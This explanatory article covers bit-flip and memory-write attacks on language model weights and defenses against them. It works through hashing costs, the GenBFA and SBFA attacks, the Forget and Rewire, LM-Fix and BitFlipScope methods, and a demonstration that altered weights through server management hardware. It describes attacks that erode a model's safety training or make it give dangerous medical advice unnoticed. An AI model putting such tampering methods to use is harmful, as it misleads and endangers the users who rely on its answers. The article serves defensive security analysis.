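| Task | Speed (gigabytes per second) | 8-bit model | 16-bit model |
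|---|---|---|---|
| Write an answer of 300 tokens | 1,000 (graphics memory) | 2.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Hash all weights, *BridgeHammer* rate | 0.124 | 65 s | 129 s |
| Hash all weights on a server's main processor | 2 | 4 s | 8 s |
| Read all weights once on the graphics processor | 1,000 | 0.008 s | 0.016 s |
| Reload from an ordinary solid-state disk | 0.5 | 16 s | 32 s |
| Reload from a fast solid-state disk | 5 | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

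The time per answer is calculated by assuming that the processor reads every weight once per token and that reading is the slowest step. This is roughly true when a model serves one user at a time.

At these speeds, hashing the 8-bit model on the main processor before every answer would raise the waiting time from 2.4 to 6.4 seconds. Hashing it once a minute would take about 7% of that processor's time, but a bit flip would then go unnoticed for 30 seconds on average. A server that writes 50 answers at once could complete about 600 answers in that time.

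The graphics processor could check much faster because it already holds the weights. SHA-256 has to process its input in order, so the program would divide the weights into blocks, hash many blocks at the same time and then hash the list of results. Reading the weights takes only as long as generating one token. If hashing took ten times as long as reading, a check would add about 3% to the time for one answer.

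Reloading from an ordinary disk takes about as long as generating seven answers, which is acceptable if attacks are rare. The times grow in proportion to the model's size unless several processors share the work.

### A few flips are enough

A language model's size does not protect it from tampering. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reports that an attack called GenBFA reduced an 8-bit Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights from 67.3% accuracy to 0% with three bit flips. GenBFA first estimates which layer is most sensitive, then narrows down the weights within that layer. *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single flip reduced several language models to near-zero accuracy. The results with CoarseHammer and sign flips also suggest that large models are vulnerable.

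*SBFA* also found critical bits in many layers and in different types of parameters, and the same flips did harm across different tasks. This is a problem for HASHTAG, which hashes only a few layers.

GenBFA's damage is easy to see because the model writes gibberish. The attack in *SilentStriker* makes answers wrong but keeps the language natural, according to *TFL* (2026). Bit flips can also weaken a model's safety training while leaving its general ability largely intact.

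A monitor that checks for gibberish or a drop in accuracy would probably miss both of these attacks. DeepDyve's method of comparing the main network's answer with a small checker's is also less useful here, because two language models can give equally good answers in different words. The counters in BARE-AI do not depend on wording, but they were not always reliable on language models.

Accuracy is an equally poor test of a repair, because a repaired model may regain its old score on general questions and still comply with requests it used to refuse. The operator can add test requests that the model should refuse, but these reveal only the failures they cover. A matching digest avoids this limitation because it shows that the repaired weights are identical to the originals.

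### Sharing the work of important weights

Forget and Rewire, published in 2024, is a hardening method for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. It spreads an important weight's contribution over two places. According to Karamat and colleagues, the method uses gradients to find weights that contribute almost nothing, deletes them, and uses their places to halve the gradients of important weights.

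In a simplified example, a weight of 0.80 receives an input of 1.0 and contributes 0.80 to a sum. The method puts a second 0.80 in place of a useless weight and gives each copy half the input:

0.80 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.80

If an MSB flip then lowers one copy by 1.28, the sum falls by 0.64 instead of 1.28. Duplication also lowers the weight's position in the attacker's ranking, whereas a honey neuron raises it.

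Karamat and colleagues say that attackers need more flips to do the same damage, with a performance loss of no more than 2%. But GenBFA needs only three flips, so even if the method doubled that number, the attack would need only six. Halving the effect of a flip also does little to protect floating-point weights, because a change of half of 10^37 is still large enough to ruin an answer.

Two other methods for transformers add detection and repair. One, for image classifiers, replaces the lowest bit of every parameter with a parity bit that makes the number of 1s even. If a single bit flips, the number becomes odd and the program sets the parameter to zero. Accuracy stayed above 85% with up to one flipped bit in 50,000. Two flips in the same parameter would go undetected because the number of 1s stays even.

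LM-Fix, built for language models, regularly runs one fixed test input and compares the result with a stored reference. If they differ, it looks for the damaged layer, row and column and calculates the original weights from redundant data, which takes up to 5% more memory. Karamat and colleagues object that a single input may not test every weight and that an attacker could choose bit flips that do not change the test result.

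### BitFlipScope: finding the damaged block

Karamat and colleagues built BitFlipScope to locate the damaged part of a language model after an attack. It has one procedure for owners who still have a clean copy and another for those who don't.

The version without a clean copy makes use of the way transformers are built. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers it receives:

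output = input + α × correction

Normally α is 1. BitFlipScope changes α for one block at a time, using eight values between 0.6 and 1.4, and measures the model's loss on test questions. In a damaged block, a larger α raises the loss and a smaller one lowers it. The loss changes much less in a healthy block. BitFlipScope adds up the sizes of the changes for each block and flags any block whose total is far from normal.

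It then sets α to 0 for that block, which removes the block's correction, and searches again in case another block is damaged. Karamat and colleagues expect the model to tolerate this because neighboring blocks often do similar work.

They tested two 8-bit Llama models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GenBFA's selection method supplied the bits to flip, and each test of a single fault used one flip:

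| Model | Accuracy before the flip | After one flip | Damaged block switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The damaged models scored 3% to 4%, so they probably failed to choose an option on most questions.

BitFlipScope found the damaged block in all eight cases, four in each model. It also found both damaged blocks in two tests on the smaller model. It raised no false alarms on the clean version of that model, even at half the threshold used to find damage. In the smaller model, 64 questions were enough to identify the block. Searching a model with 32 blocks takes 256 runs over the questions, or 64 if the program tries only two values of α.

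The repair is crude. In the larger model, it switches off roughly 200 million undamaged weights to remove the effect of one bad bit, and accuracy remains 13 points below the original. This may be a reasonable stopgap for a device that cannot obtain a clean copy. But the search works only if the damage changes the loss noticeably, and every flip in these tests was chosen to do so. An attack that changes a few answers, or only the model's refusals, might not change the loss enough for the search to find the damaged block.

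Karamat and colleagues tested 8-bit models because, they say, a bit flip changes a weight more when the weight has fewer bits. The floating-point examples show the opposite for exponent bits, so the method also needs testing on 16-bit models.

### Repair with a clean reference

If the owner has a clean copy of the model, BitFlipScope runs both copies on the same inputs and compares the numbers that pass between their blocks. The numbers stay almost identical up to the damaged block and then diverge. BitFlipScope then compares the two main parts of that block, hashes the weight arrays in the part that differs and examines only the arrays whose hashes don't match. Replacing the damaged array restored the original accuracy in every test.

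In an example with 16 blocks, this takes about 17 million weight comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Karamat and colleagues argue that comparing or reloading a whole model is often impractical because disks and networks are slow. They add that saved copies can be damaged or exist only as a series of partial updates.

The saving is smaller than it appears from those numbers, because running both models means reading nearly all their weights anyway. An owner can avoid needing the second model by storing a SHA-256 digest of each weight array in advance. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights has about 290 arrays, so the digests would take up only 9.3 KB. A mismatch would identify the damaged array. Most arrays are no larger than 59 megabytes at 8 bits per weight, so the owner could reload one from an ordinary disk in about 0.12 seconds. Unlike a comparison of behavior, checking the digests would also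 find flips that leave the model's ordinary answers unchanged.

### Rewriting weights from inside the server

An attacker who can write to memory can change many bits at once. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes such an attack, which the security company demonstrated in partnership with NVIDIA. Its researchers changed a model's weights remotely, making it give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another example, the altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. The attack took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it.

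The demonstration assumed a great deal of access. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the attacker must first get into either the data processing unit, an extra processor that handles a server's network and storage traffic, or the baseboard management controller, a small computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. From the data processing unit, the attacker can then read and change the code and data in the machine's memory, with no limit of 50 flips.

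*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that the machine hosting the model is the easiest target. An attacker could plausibly get into a management controller as well. NVIDIA found 18 vulnerabilities in a firmware package that is common in data-center servers. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from several manufacturers. It also reported that anyone could reach 86,000 controllers over the internet, though some of these may not be vulnerable.

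*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. The company also announced a new security platform. Eclypsium says the protections work only as well as operators configure and use them. Both can be right because the attack required some protections to be off. The demonstration therefore shows what an attacker can do on a badly configured server, but it is not evidence that a well-configured one is open to the same attack. Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible.

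### Which defenses still help against general write access?

Hardening gives a large language model very little protection against an attacker who can overwrite its weights quickly. Ruining RA-BNN's ResNet-20 takes 1,150 bit flips, but that number is an obstacle only when each flip takes effort. An attacker who can write one gigabyte per second could replace 1,150 8-bit weights in about a microsecond, and all 8 billion 8-bit weights of a language model in eight seconds. The attacker could also install a different model, which would have none of the original's hardening.

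Other defenses fail for related reasons. ECC memory calculates new check bits for whatever a device writes, so the altered weights look valid. Refreshing or moving rows doesn't help because the attacker isn't using Rowhammer. An attacker who can read memory can also see ObfusBFA's layout.

A full hash can still reveal the change if it covers the copy in use. Verifying the file before loading leaves what Eclypsium's researchers call an "integrity gap" (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) showed this gap with a small transformer. A malicious software library changed the weights in graphics memory while the file on disk stayed the same, so a check of the file would have passed.

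The hash should also cover adapters (small sets of extra weights that tune a model for a task) and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). An attacker with general write access could change either one without changing the main weights.

The attacker can also alter a hashing program that runs on the compromised server. A safer design would have the graphics processor hash the weights and sign the result with a key the rest of the server cannot read, so that a separate machine could verify it. The checks should come at unpredictable times, because an attacker who can change the weights in less than a minute could otherwise restore the originals just before each check.

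A clean copy remains useful if it is on read-only storage or another machine and the attacker cannot change it during loading. But the operator first has to remove the attacker from the management controller or data processing unit, or move the model to a clean server.
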